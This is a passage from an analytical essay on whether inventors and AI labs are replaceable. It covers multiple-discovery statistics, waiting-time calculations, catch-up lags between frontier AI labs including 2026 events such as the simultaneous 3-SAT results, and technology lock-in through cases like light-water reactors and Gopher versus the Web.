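The results differ for inventions that became famous. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, an article for the newsletter Construction Physics, Potter (2025) examined about 190 inventions dated between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He found some parallel effort for 105 of them (55%) and parallel successes or near-successes for 72 (38%).

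The larger figure includes people who only described a workable idea. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, more than 20 years before Bell Labs built one, but he almost certainly could not have made it work with the materials of the time. The figure also includes serious attempts that failed. Wilhelm Ostwald, for example, tried to make ammonia under high pressure with a metal catalyst, and Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later succeeded. The smaller figure covers cases such as stainless steel, which seven men in four countries discovered without knowing of one another. Potter tried to exclude copies, so Thomas Hancock's method for vulcanizing rubber does not count, because Hancock apparently worked it out from a sample of Charles Goodyear's product.

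The smaller figure is the better guide to replacement, because a failed attempt to make ammonia could not have replaced the successful one. Potter found no parallel success for 62% of these inventions. Some of them would still have had a second inventor soon afterwards if the first inventor's success hadn't made further work pointless. Others may have had a second inventor whom historians never recorded.

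Potter's rates are probably higher than the 2–3% in ordinary science mainly because important problems attract more people. Hill and Stein tested this by predicting how many citations a protein's structure would receive, using only facts that scientists had before they began work. Unlike a list of famous inventions, these predictions don't rely on hindsight. The proteins with the highest predicted value attracted far more teams. Papers on proteins that two teams solved independently also averaged 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the others.

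Part of the gap comes from the way Potter counted. Historians write much more about the rivals of famous inventors than about those of obscure ones, and Potter accepted parallel efforts that were many years apart, while most of the other studies required them to be nearly simultaneous. An invention's importance probably raises the rate a good deal, but we can't say exactly how much.

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, makes a stronger claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011). He argues that almost every significant new technology was invented by two or more teams, working independently, at about the same time. He adds that the exceptions are often accidents. He gives several reasons. A new demand or a newly cheap component sets many people to work at once, and they all draw on the same knowledge and face the same physical laws. Invention also usually proceeds in small steps,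 so people who have reached the same step are likely to take the next one at about the same time.

Lemley's statistical evidence is weaker than these reasons. Ogburn and Thomas's list can't support a statement about "almost all" inventions, because it doesn't include the total number of inventions for comparison. Lemley also cites research that 90% to 98% of modern patent lawsuits target independent inventors rather than copiers, but patents that end up in court are not typical. Much of the argument therefore rests on case histories, some of which are strong. Eight people have a claim to inventing the steamboat, and the US Supreme Court found that Samuel Morse and three Europeans had invented the telegraph so close together in time that none could fairly be accused of copying.

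Others are disputed. Lemley says that Thomas Edison did not invent the light bulb "in any meaningful sense", because William Sawyer and Albon Man had already patented one and Edison merely found a better filament. John Howells and Ron Katznelson replied in a critique that they summarized on the patent-law site IPWatchdog. They point out that in the case Lemley cites, the Supreme Court upheld a ruling for Edison that had found Sawyer and Man's patent invalid. Sawyer and Man's lamps lasted only a few hours, while Edison's invention led to lamps that lasted a hundred times as long, which made electric lighting economic after three decades of failed attempts. They conclude that nobody else made Edison's invention at the same time.

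That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Joseph Swan's career. Swan had made a working bulb by 1860, though it soon burned out, according to *The Messy Reality Behind Thomas Edison’s ‘Genius’*, a book extract published by Science Friday. Potter counts the incandescent bulb as a multiple invention because Edison and Swan both patented one in 1880. Lemley writes that Swan won a lawsuit in England that forced Edison to merge their businesses there. Edison seems to have had a replacement in Swan, although Howells and Katznelson are right that a lamp that lasts only hours is not a substitute for a practical one.

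They also reject Lemley's treatment of James Watt and the steam engine. Lemley argues that Watt contributed a particular design, not the basic idea, and quotes a historian who thinks others were experimenting along similar lines. By Potter's standards, this is evidence of parallel effort, but it isn't enough to show that someone else was about to build an engine as good as Watt's. The disagreement over both men is largely about what counts as the same invention. The more broadly we describe an invention, the more inventors it has, and an estimate of the delay for any light bulb may be far too short for one worth buying.

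### From frequency to delay

Clancy turns these frequencies into waiting times. Suppose an inventor abandons an idea, and in every later year there is the same chance *p* that someone else completes it. Then

> chance of no rediscovery in *T* years = (1 − *p*)^*T*

The average wait, *W*, is 1/*p* years. The wait lasts at least one year, and with probability 1 − *p* it continues, with an average of *W* years still to go. So *W* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*W*, which gives *W* = 1/*p*.

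| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Chance of none in 20 years | Average wait | Rediscovery more likely than not by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (Clancy's upper estimate for patents) | 85% | 125 years | year 87 |
| 2.5% (ordinary science) | 60% | 40 years | year 28 |
| 10% (Clancy's illustration for an important discovery) | 12% | 10 years | year 7 |
| 30% (an invented figure for a crowded field) | 0.1% | 3.3 years | year 2 |

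The 2.5% in the second row is a risk per project, not per year. If a project takes two years, the yearly risk is about half as large, and the chance that nobody makes the discovery in 20 years rises from 60% to 78%. The 10% in the third row is an assumption Clancy chose to show how much the answer changes if important ideas attract several times as many people.

The formula also suggests that the time window could explain part of the contrast between ordinary and major inventions. At 2.5% a year, 40% of inventions would have a second inventor within 20 years, close to the 38% that Potter found. A window that long could therefore produce his result even if major inventions were no easier to replace than ordinary ones. But the window can explain only part of the difference, because many of his pairs were nearly simultaneous. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, for example, both patented integrated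 circuits in 1959.

Merton's warning about cutting the number of researchers can be put in the same terms. If ten teams each have an independent 2.5% chance of success a year, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.975^10, or 22%, and the average wait is about 4.5 years. With nine teams, the average wait is about 4.9 years. Each team is therefore nearly replaceable while the others continue, since losing it delays success by only about five months. But if nine of the ten teams stop, the average wait rises to 40 years.

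This calculation assumes the teams are equally good. Merton's own account of scientific genius suggests they may not be. He argued that others would eventually rediscover what a great scientist found, but that it would take many of them to do it. Likewise, it might take several labs together to replace one with unusually good researchers, and counting the remaining labs would then underestimate the delay.

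*p* also varies a lot between ideas, so its average can give a misleading estimate of the wait. If half of all ideas have a 10% yearly chance of rediscovery and half have a 1% chance, the average wait is 55 years, because the first half take 10 years on average and the second half take 100. Calculating the wait from the average chance of 5.5% would give only about 18 years.

### When the chance of rediscovery changes

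In practice, *p* often changes. In *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, Whitty (2018) collects multiple discoveries that followed what he calls an "unlocking idea". In 1859 Bernhard Riemann set out a plan for proving the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out as they get larger, and in 1896 two mathematicians independently completed proofs. In 2005 three others ended a stalemate of almost 20 years over how close together primes can be, and in 2013 Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made separate advances that built on their work. The unlocking idea raised the chance of success from close to zero for everyone to a high level for several people at once.

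Suppose the yearly chance of rediscovery starts at 2.5% and rises by 2.5 percentage points each year as related knowledge accumulates. Rediscovery then becomes more likely than not by year 7, compared with year 28 if the chance stays at 2.5%. A rising chance therefore makes individual inventors much easier to replace than a constant chance would.

The missing ingredient can also be physical. A working version of Lilienfeld's transistor required better materials, and would have required them even if he had never thought of it. If a lack of chips is the main thing delaying transformative AI, growth in computing power will raise every frontier lab's chance of success at about the same time, and the loss of one lab will matter less. The history of invention supports this part of the compute argument more than any other.

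But *p* can also stay low for a long time, or fall. Whitty describes a theorem about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry, which Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott proved independently in 1979. Most of it was already in a book that Camille Jordan published in 1870. Mathematicians had overlooked it for over a century, perhaps because they had little use for it until they were close to classifying all the basic finite groups. Whitty also suspects that multiples are rarer when a result depends on elaborate technical methods, since few specialists can use them and those specialists tend to coordinate their work. Frontier AI is partly similar, because only a few companies can afford the largest experiments, so a hard problem there may have fewer potential solvers than the size of the field suggests.

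### Science divided by war and politics

Once a discovery is public, researchers have little reason to make it again, so historians rarely see how long someone else would have taken to make it. Wars and closed borders come closer to a proper test, because they stop researchers from learning what others have found.

The First World War split science in this way. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, whose study Clancy describes, found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and that the share of citations to enemy scientists' papers fell by 85%. To see whether the two sides kept working on the same things, they translated paper titles into English and compared each paper with the five most similar ones from other countries. Before the war, papers from the two sides were about as similar as one would expect from the flow of ideas between them. From 1914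 until the war ended, the two sides' papers grew less similar each year. The papers stopped diverging when journals began to circulate again, but did not fully converge.

If discoveries depended only on what was already known, the two sides should have kept doing similar research. But the study measures topics, not individual results, and the war lasted only four years. Two groups can come to study mostly different topics and still make the same few important discoveries.

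The Cold War separated Soviet and American researchers for decades. George Borjas and Kirk Doran, also in Clancy's review, studied what happened when the Soviet Union collapsed and its mathematicians could work freely with Americans. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov had built a school in probability and related subjects, and his students included Vladimir Arnold. Americans had done much less in those areas than expected for the size of their profession. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck for 20 years on a problem that nobody in America could help with, and then learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. American citations of Soviet papers rose sharply once contact resumed.

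So some valuable mathematics had no second discoverer for decades, even though the United States had many able mathematicians. Yet Borjas and Doran found little change in the total number of papers or in how often others cited them. That is surprising if each side had been missing many of the other's most important ideas. Either those ideas had reached the other side anyway, or both sides had found them independently.

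Whitty's examples show that the second of these happened. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved that a fast method for one logic problem would give a fast method for a huge class of other problems. Leonid Levin found a roughly equivalent result in Moscow at the same time. In 1954 Americans published a basic theorem about the greatest flow a network can carry, and two years later Anton Kotzig proved a restricted version in Bratislava. In the early 1960s Ray Solomonoff, an American, also came up with Kolmogorov's way of measuring the complexity of a piece of information. All these results are central to fields where governments and industry on both sides wanted answers. Work without a counterpart came more often from a particular school with its own interests.

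A few examples can't show how general this pattern is. Clancy suggests that a better test would be to take the 100 most cited Soviet papers that had not reached the West and look for a comparable American discovery for each.

### A visible goal with uncertain details

Clancy concludes that the main course of science and technology is robust to the loss of individual inventors, but its finer details are not. If people can see in advance that something will be important, many will try to do it, and someone will probably succeed even if the first inventor drops out. Ideas whose importance is clear only in retrospect depend more on individual inventors, because few people are looking for them.

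Potter has some evidence against that last point. His list includes inventions whose importance became clear only later, such as electrical induction, and second inventors are still common in the list. But he did not compare the rate for these inventions with the rate for those whose importance was clear at the time, and he considers this evidence weak.

Transformative AI is an extreme case of a visible, important problem that attracts many people, so the 40-year wait for an ordinary idea is a poor guide. If a leading lab dropped out, the wait for a replacement would probably be much closer to the time labs now take to match one another's models.

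Even if rivals could replace each discovery quickly, the total delay could be long. Transformative AI is likely to require many advances, and if a lab closes, rivals have to replace everything it would have contributed. Suppose the lab would have supplied six of the necessary advances, and rivals would take two months longer to make each. The delay may be only two months if the advances are independent and rivals can work on them at the same time, but it is a year if each advance depends on the one before. One of the six might also be an idea whose value nobody else recognizes, in which case the delay could be much longer than any estimate that assumes rivals know what to look for.

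The details of the system are also less predictable than its arrival. Li and colleagues observe that science would still have advanced if we had used Church's framework for computation instead of Turing's. Those two frameworks are mathematically equivalent, so the choice between them did not change what computers could do. But two labs could build equally capable AI systems that differ in something more important, such as whether they follow their developers' intentions. A replacement that arrives only a few months later can therefore still change the outcome, if its design is different and lasts.

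## How quickly AI labs match one another

In recent years, AI labs have usually matched one another's best models within a year, and often within a few months. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Google announced a comparable model, Gemini Ultra, that December, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. The catch-up lag, the time a rival takes to match a lab's new capability, was nine to twelve months for GPT-4.

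The lag was shorter for reasoning models. OpenAI introduced them with a preview of o1 in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores in mathematics and coding, in January 2025, four months after the preview but only about six weeks after the full version of o1. DeepSeek also seems to have needed less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training at 4 × 10^24 operations and speculates that o1's took ten times as many.

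### The gaps in 2026

The best data compare closed models, which customers can only use through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI has found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

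Other measures give quite different results. *How far behind is open-source AI?* pairs each leading open-weight model with the first closed model to get the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

| Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic behind GPT-4 | 9–12 |
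| DeepSeek R1 behind the o1 preview | 4 |
| Open-weight models, Artificial Analysis index, December 2024 | 9.8 |
| Open-weight models, Artificial Analysis index, mid-2026 | about 2–3.5 |
| Open-weight models, Epoch AI's index, since January 2026 | 4 |
| Open-weight models, public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The last two rows suggest that some of the catching up is only apparent. Developers can train for well-known tests, which raises scores on those tests more than it raises general ability. The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was 2.2 months behind the closed frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, but a reader who compared it with several closed models in the comments on *How far behind are open models?* got lags of five to nine months. The trend also differs between the two analyses. The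 gap is smallest around the release of R1 in the one with 17 benchmarks, and in 2026 in the other.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures also roughly measure the gap between the United States and China. Epoch AI judges that this gap has stayed about the same, even though American labs have far more computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years, because of American export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be widening.

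If a leading lab withdrew, though, its replacement would probably be another leading lab rather than the best open-weight developer. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts only four substantial providers of closed models. The top three change order from one ranking to another, so the gaps between them are too small to measure reliably in months. Any lead among them is probably no more than a month or two.

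### Claude Mythos Preview

A lab can still pull ahead suddenly. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's best models had been improving by about 13.6 points a year on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend. At the old rate, Anthropic would have reached the same score about five months later. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above the trend, within the normal error.

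Mythos Preview's five-month lead is relative to Anthropic's own past trend, so its lead over rival labs could be different. If another lab had been two months ahead of Anthropic's trend that April, Mythos Preview would have been only three months ahead of that lab.

How quickly rivals could respond also depends on what caused the jump. Anthropic credited its human researchers but gave no details, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that the company had enlarged or improved pretraining. A rival with enough chips could match a larger training run as soon as it finished one of its own. If Anthropic used a new method, rivals would first have to work out what it was.

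The date when another lab matched Mythos Preview is hard to determine exactly, because Anthropic's version of the index includes internal tests that rivals' models have not taken. OpenAI had probably passed it in mathematics by 8 September. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced that day that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. This suggests a lag of at most five months in mathematics. The lag may have been much shorter, since OpenAI described the internal model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", so the company had probably reached the level of Mythos Preview some time before.

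### Two refutations of the same hypothesis

In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. This looks like a multiple discovery, the same result reached independently by separate groups. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether a set of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. Checking every combination of values for *n* variables takes about 2^*n* steps. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. Both labs found algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for large enough problems they take fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps, however small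 *c* is.

The dates are fairly clear:

- **6 October:** OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 other open problems.
- **16 October:** An internal Claude model found Anthropic's core algorithm, according to the company.
- **25 October:** OpenAI's manuscript on the hypothesis carries this date.
- **26 October:** OpenAI announced its refutation in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.
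- **27 October:** Anthropic posted its own paper at 05:12 UTC, when it was still the evening of the 26th in California.

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company's model worked without human input and describes OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent. Самойлова's article for the Russian science site N+1, *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (2026), also treats the two results as independent. If Anthropic's date is right, its model cannot have used OpenAI's proof, which came out ten days later. OpenAI cannot have used Anthropic's paper either, because OpenAI announced its result first. But we have only Anthropic's word for the date of its discovery, and OpenAI's model could have found its proof well before 25 October, so we can't tell which lab was first.

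The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The hypothesis had stood for 27 years, and two discoveries made on random dates in that period would have had about a 0.2% chance of falling within ten days of each other. More likely, both labs' models became good enough at about the same time. Many mathematical results that several people found independently also followed an idea that made them possible, but here the cause was a general improvement in AI rather than a particular theorem.

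The labs also influenced each other in a weaker sense. Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the release of 6 October, which included a proof of the unique games conjecture, another famous problem in the field. Anyone who read the release learned that AI could now settle such questions, ten days before Anthropic's model found its algorithm. Both labs' models had presumably learned from much of the same published research. They may have used similar approaches, since both algorithms count the solutions to a 3-SAT problem, which is harder than deciding whether one exists.

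Two other cases from 2026 show how AI makes it harder to judge whether discoveries are independent. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI made its Navier–Stokes announcement 12 hours after the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced his work with Levent Alpöge. The pair had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on the drafts, and told readers that he did not know and was not accusing anyone. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work early, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In July, two groups had each used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to solve the same cryptography problem. Hall discusses whether such discoveries are independent in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*. If both groups got the key idea from the model, their discoveries may not be independent.

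The 3-SAT results are a stronger case than either of these, because two companies used their own models. They are good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic were within weeks of each other on at least one very hard problem. They don't show how often one lab could have replaced the other, because they are only one pair and OpenAI solved hundreds of problems that month. Anthropic's models might have solved many of the others too, but Anthropic had little reason to try once OpenAI had published the answers. The old lists of multiples also leave out discoveries that other people might have made but had little reason to pursue after the first publication.

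### Why the lag differs from the delay

A catch-up lag is the time a rival takes to match an existing leader. The counterfactual delay is how much later the capability would have arrived without that leader. This delay is often longer than the lag because the leader helps its rivals catch up.

When a lab achieves something new, its rivals first learn that it can be done. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other athletes ran a mile in under four minutes soon after Roger Bannister first did in 1954. Rivals can also read the leading lab's papers, hire its researchers and hear about its methods from friends. Academics working from limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

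Trailing labs can also learn from the leader's model through distillation, in which a developer has a strong model produce many answers and trains a weaker model on them. DeepSeek used R1 to train a model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so the method has limits. Anthropic has accused the Chinese labs MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models. About 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for part, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

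In a simple example, this help halves a rival's expected lag. Suppose the rival is about to start work on a capability when the leader releases a model that has it. The rival has three plausible approaches, only one of which will succeed, and each takes four months to try. Trying them one at a time without the leader's help, it would succeed after four, eight or twelve months, or eight on average. If the leader's model reveals which approach works, the rival needs only four months.

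Epoch AI's figures suggest that real rivals get a good deal of help. Even a lab that knew how to copy a new model might need three months to train its own. The average lag is four months, so a rival has about one month to find out what the leader did, unless it was already working on something similar. But Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed most of their need for research.

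Other effects shorten the delay from losing a leading lab. A lab that expects to copy others may do less research of its own than it would with nobody to copy. If a leading lab closes, its rivals may also get its chips and staff. And if a lab withdraws today, its rivals keep what they have already learned from it. The delay from a withdrawal today should therefore be shorter than if the lab had never existed, and closer to the measured lag.

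Secrecy distorts the lag itself. Most comparisons use the dates on which companies released their models, but companies often hold models back for testing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release. If the leader holds its model for six months and the follower holds an equal one for two, then

> public lag = true lag + months the follower waits − months the leader waits

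and a public lag of four months hides a true lag of eight. The error can also be in the opposite direction, if the follower is the more cautious of the two. The labs' mathematical results in September and October came from internal models, so a ranking of released products would have been a poor guide to which company was ahead.

### How long a lead lasts

We can turn a typical lag into the chance that a lead lasts. Suppose that rivals have the same chance of matching a new capability every month, and that the median lag is four months. Half of all leads then end within four months, half of the remainder end in the next four, and so on:

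> chance that no rival has caught up after *t* months = (1/2)^(*t*/4)

After 12 months this is 1/8, or 12.5%. The monthly chance of catching up is about 16%. The result depends heavily on the median:

| Median lag | Still ahead after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 4 months | 59% | 35% | 12.5% |
| 8 months | 77% | 59% | 35% |

The same formula shows how much each rival matters. If three independent rivals each had a median catch-up time of 12 months, the median time until the first of them caught up would be four months. With only two rivals, it would be six months.

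A constant monthly chance of catching up is not very realistic. If nobody can catch up in less than the three months it takes to train a model, and half of the remaining leads end in each month after that, the median lead is still four months. But the leader is then certain to stay ahead for three months and has only a 0.2% chance of staying ahead for a year. Long leads are more likely if some advances are harder to copy than others. If half of advances have a median lag of two months and the other half have a median lag of ten, the overall median is still about four months, but 23% of leads last a year. A leader whose method is unusually hard to copy could therefore stay ahead for much longer than the median.

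These calculations concern a single capability, and the leader keeps improving while its rivals work to match it. Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep gaining new abilities. A rival that always matches the leader after four months never overtakes it, and would reach transformative AI four months later. So the 12.5% is the chance that rivals still can't do what the leader did a year ago, and the chance that the same lab is still in first place could be higher.

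### When AI does more of the research

AI does a growing share of the labs' research, which could make catching up easier. AI agents are well suited to reproducing a known result because they can check their work against the original. The search can also be cheap. Anthropic's model found its 3-SAT algorithm using 14 million output tokens, which would cost $350 at an assumed price of $25 per million. That figure excludes failed attempts and the cost of building the model. And when a lab sells access to its best model, rivals can use that model in their own research.

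But a lab can keep that model to itself. Epoch AI expects that companies with the best models and the most chips will increasingly use them to speed up their own research, and that this could widen their lead even if their share of the world's compute stays the same. Restricting access also makes distillation harder, and Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos Preview to the public may have had this effect.

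Suppose two labs progress at the same speed, with one four months behind. The leader then builds a model that doubles its speed. If the follower matches that model four months later and doubles its speed too, it is still four months behind, but that lag now equals eight months of progress at the original speed. If the follower never speeds up, perhaps because it has too few chips to run enough AI researchers, then a year after the leader's breakthrough the gap equals 16 months of progress at the original speed.

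The evidence so far fits the first case better than the second. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled since October 2025. Yet a year later OpenAI refuted the same hypothesis at about the same time, and Google and OpenAI remained close to Anthropic in public rankings. Either the other leading labs have sped up too, or Anthropic was catching up with them. But lags of a few months come from a period when labs could study one another's models, and they may be a poor guide to a period when the most useful models never leave the company that built them.

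## Cases where the inventor shaped the technology

A fifteenth-century clock in Florence cathedral runs anticlockwise. Clockmakers had not yet settled on a direction, and the anticlockwise convention died out after about 1550. Somebody was bound to build mechanical clocks, but the gears could turn the hands either way. An invention can be inevitable while its form is open, because several designs may meet the same need using the same knowledge.

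A replacement lab that builds a different system changes the outcome only if the difference lasts. Early designs sometimes last because of lock-in, which means that switching away from them has become too costly. We can ask the same four questions about any case where an inventor seems to have shaped a technology:

- Was a different design available at about the same time?
- Did the choice turn on particular people?
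- Did it last?
- Did it matter?

The inventor had a large counterfactual impact on the technology's form only if the answer to all four is yes.

### Arthur's model

The economist Brian Arthur used the clock as an example of a more general process, in which small early events can decide which technology wins. His *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) became the standard account of this process. The model first appeared in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

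Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Each user's old equipment wears out at an unpredictable time. The user then picks whichever new technology is worth more at that moment and keeps it. Half the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns: each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because manufacturers learn from experience.

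Suppose a user who prefers B values it at *b* and A at *a* before anyone has adopted either, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds *s* to its value. This user will choose A when

> *a* + *s* × (adopters of A) > *b* + *s* × (adopters of B)

which is the same as

> A's lead in adopters > (*b* − *a*) / *s*

If a user prefers B by 10 units and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 units to its value, the threshold is a lead of 10/2 = 5 adopters. Once A leads by six, its lead is worth 12 units, which outweighs the preference for B. From then on, everyone chooses A.

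If the users who prefer A also do so by 10 units, B wins once it gets six users ahead. Until one side has that lead, each new user is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Each side has a 50% chance of winning, and it takes 36 users on average for one of them to win. But if a government makes a few purchases of A before anyone else chooses, A's chance of winning rises to (6 + number of early purchases)/12.

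| Government's early purchases of A | Chance that A takes the whole market |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 6 | 100% |

The timing of these purchases matters. If B already leads by 100, every new user will still choose B even after three orders for A. Arthur likewise concluded that small subsidies can't reopen a market that has locked in.

The winner may also be the worse technology in the long run, even when chance plays no part. Suppose all users are alike. A is worth 10 units at the start and gains 1 with each adopter, while B is worth 5 and gains 3. The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 20 adopters A is worth 30 units, but B would have been worth 65 if the same people had chosen it. Each user chose the better option available at the time. An early user of B would have had to accept a worse technology, mostly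 for the benefit of later users.

None of this happens without increasing returns. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first, so it tends to share the market with other sources of electricity. Two technologies can also share a market if their returns increase at first and then level off.

Arthur assumes in his model that nobody owns the technologies or can manipulate the competition between them, so accidents of timing decide which one wins. But in real cases, an inventor, an owner or a large buyer often gives one design its early lead on purpose.

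### The light-water reactor

Nuclear power fits the model well. A reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away from the fuel, and most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they split more uranium. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both purposes. In the 1950s Britain and France developed reactors that used graphite as the moderator and gas as the coolant, and Canada developed one that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Today more than 80% of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors.

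Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), explained the dominance of light water reactors mainly by the US Navy's early choice of them for submarines. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, put a reactor cooled by pressurised water into the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, which went to sea in 1955. He tried liquid sodium in the second, *Seawolf*, but the Navy soon replaced that reactor with a water-cooled one.

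Rickover also ran the project to build the first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, the fastest way was to adapt a reactor designed for an aircraft carrier. The station was running less than four years after construction began. Milton Shaw, who led the team, took charge of the government's civilian reactor development in 1964 and directed public research money. The Navy therefore gave light water a tested design and engineers who knew it.

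Manufacturers then increased light water's lead by selling complete plants at a fixed price. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) recounts that they lost heavily on 14 of these contracts, but that the low prices convinced many electricity companies that nuclear power was cheap. Those companies ordered more plants without fixed prices. The actual costs of building and running the earliest commercial plants came out only after customers had ordered most of the plants that now exist. Unlike Arthur's users, these buyers did not know what each technology was worth when they chose, so light water's early lead counted for more than its actual performance.

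The choice of pressurised water for submarines probably didn't depend much on Rickover. The Soviet Union also used it in its first nuclear submarine, which entered service in 1958, and such reactors are compact, which suits a submarine. The choice for civilian power was less predictable, since Britain, France and Canada all chose other designs. Without Rickover's programme, the United States might have done the same, or at least taken longer to commit to a design. France gave up its gas-cooled design for light water in 1969, by which time American manufacturers had much more experience to offer.

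It is harder to say whether the choice did harm. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) argues that the adoption of light-water reactors blocked designs that were safer and more economical. Light-water reactors do have a serious weakness. Their fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and can melt if the cooling water stops, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011.

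But the claim compares reactors with a long record of real faults with others that few people have built. Rickover mocked such comparisons in a 1953 memo, writing that reactors on paper are always simple, small and cheap, while real ones are late, expensive and complicated. The alternatives that engineers did build have a mixed record. Britain ordered Dungeness B, an advanced gas-cooled station, in 1965, and it produced no electricity until 1983. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl was graphite-moderated. Light water's lead clearly lasted, and one programme was probably a large part of the reason, but we can't tell whether the world would have been safer with a different winner. We should expect this uncertainty under Arthur's model, because the losing technology never gets the development that would show how good it could have been.

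### The Web and Gopher

Reactors last for decades and cost billions, so their persistence isn't very surprising. The World Wide Web, however, won with software that anyone could copy in minutes. Its early rival was Gopher, which programmers at the University of Minnesota released in 1991. Both let people follow links to documents on distant computers, but Gopher put the links in separate menus, while the Web put them inside the documents.

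Gopher was well ahead of the Web at first. In March 1992 both teams presented their work at a meeting of internet engineers in San Diego. MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016) reports that many attendees already used Gopher, while those who saw Tim Berners-Lee present the Web did not find it especially promising. Berners-Lee, who worked at the physics laboratory CERN in Geneva, suggested combining the two systems. Mark McCahill, who led the Gopher team, turned him down after looking at the Web, which then had no pictures and ran on only one kind of computer.

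In February 1993 the University of Minnesota said it would charge some commercial users of its Gopher software. In a discussion thread, *gopher licensing*, Johnson (1993) of the University of Oregon asked whether the university also claimed the protocol, the set of rules that lets programs communicate. McCahill replied that the university claimed only its own code, and that people who wrote Gopher programs independently could do what they liked with them. But one of the developers admitted that no lawyers had really looked at the policy, and a commercial provider in the thread was reluctant to build services on Gopher's new version.

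Two weeks later Franks (1993), in *FYI*, reacted to fees that would have cost scholarly journals $5,000 a year plus 7.5% of their gross receipts. Franks, a mathematician who had defended McCahill's earlier answer, now thought there was a good chance that "greed has killed gopher" and called this a golden opportunity for the Web. A former IBM employee recalls in Meshed Insights' *WWW* (2013) that his team considered Gopher but worried that running a server might require a licence, and also found it more complicated.

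On 30 April 1993, CERN put the Web's basic software into the public domain. In a statement reproduced in Smith and Flückiger's *Licensing the Web*, CERN declared that it "relinquishes all intellectual property rights to this code". Anyone could then use, change or sell the software without paying.

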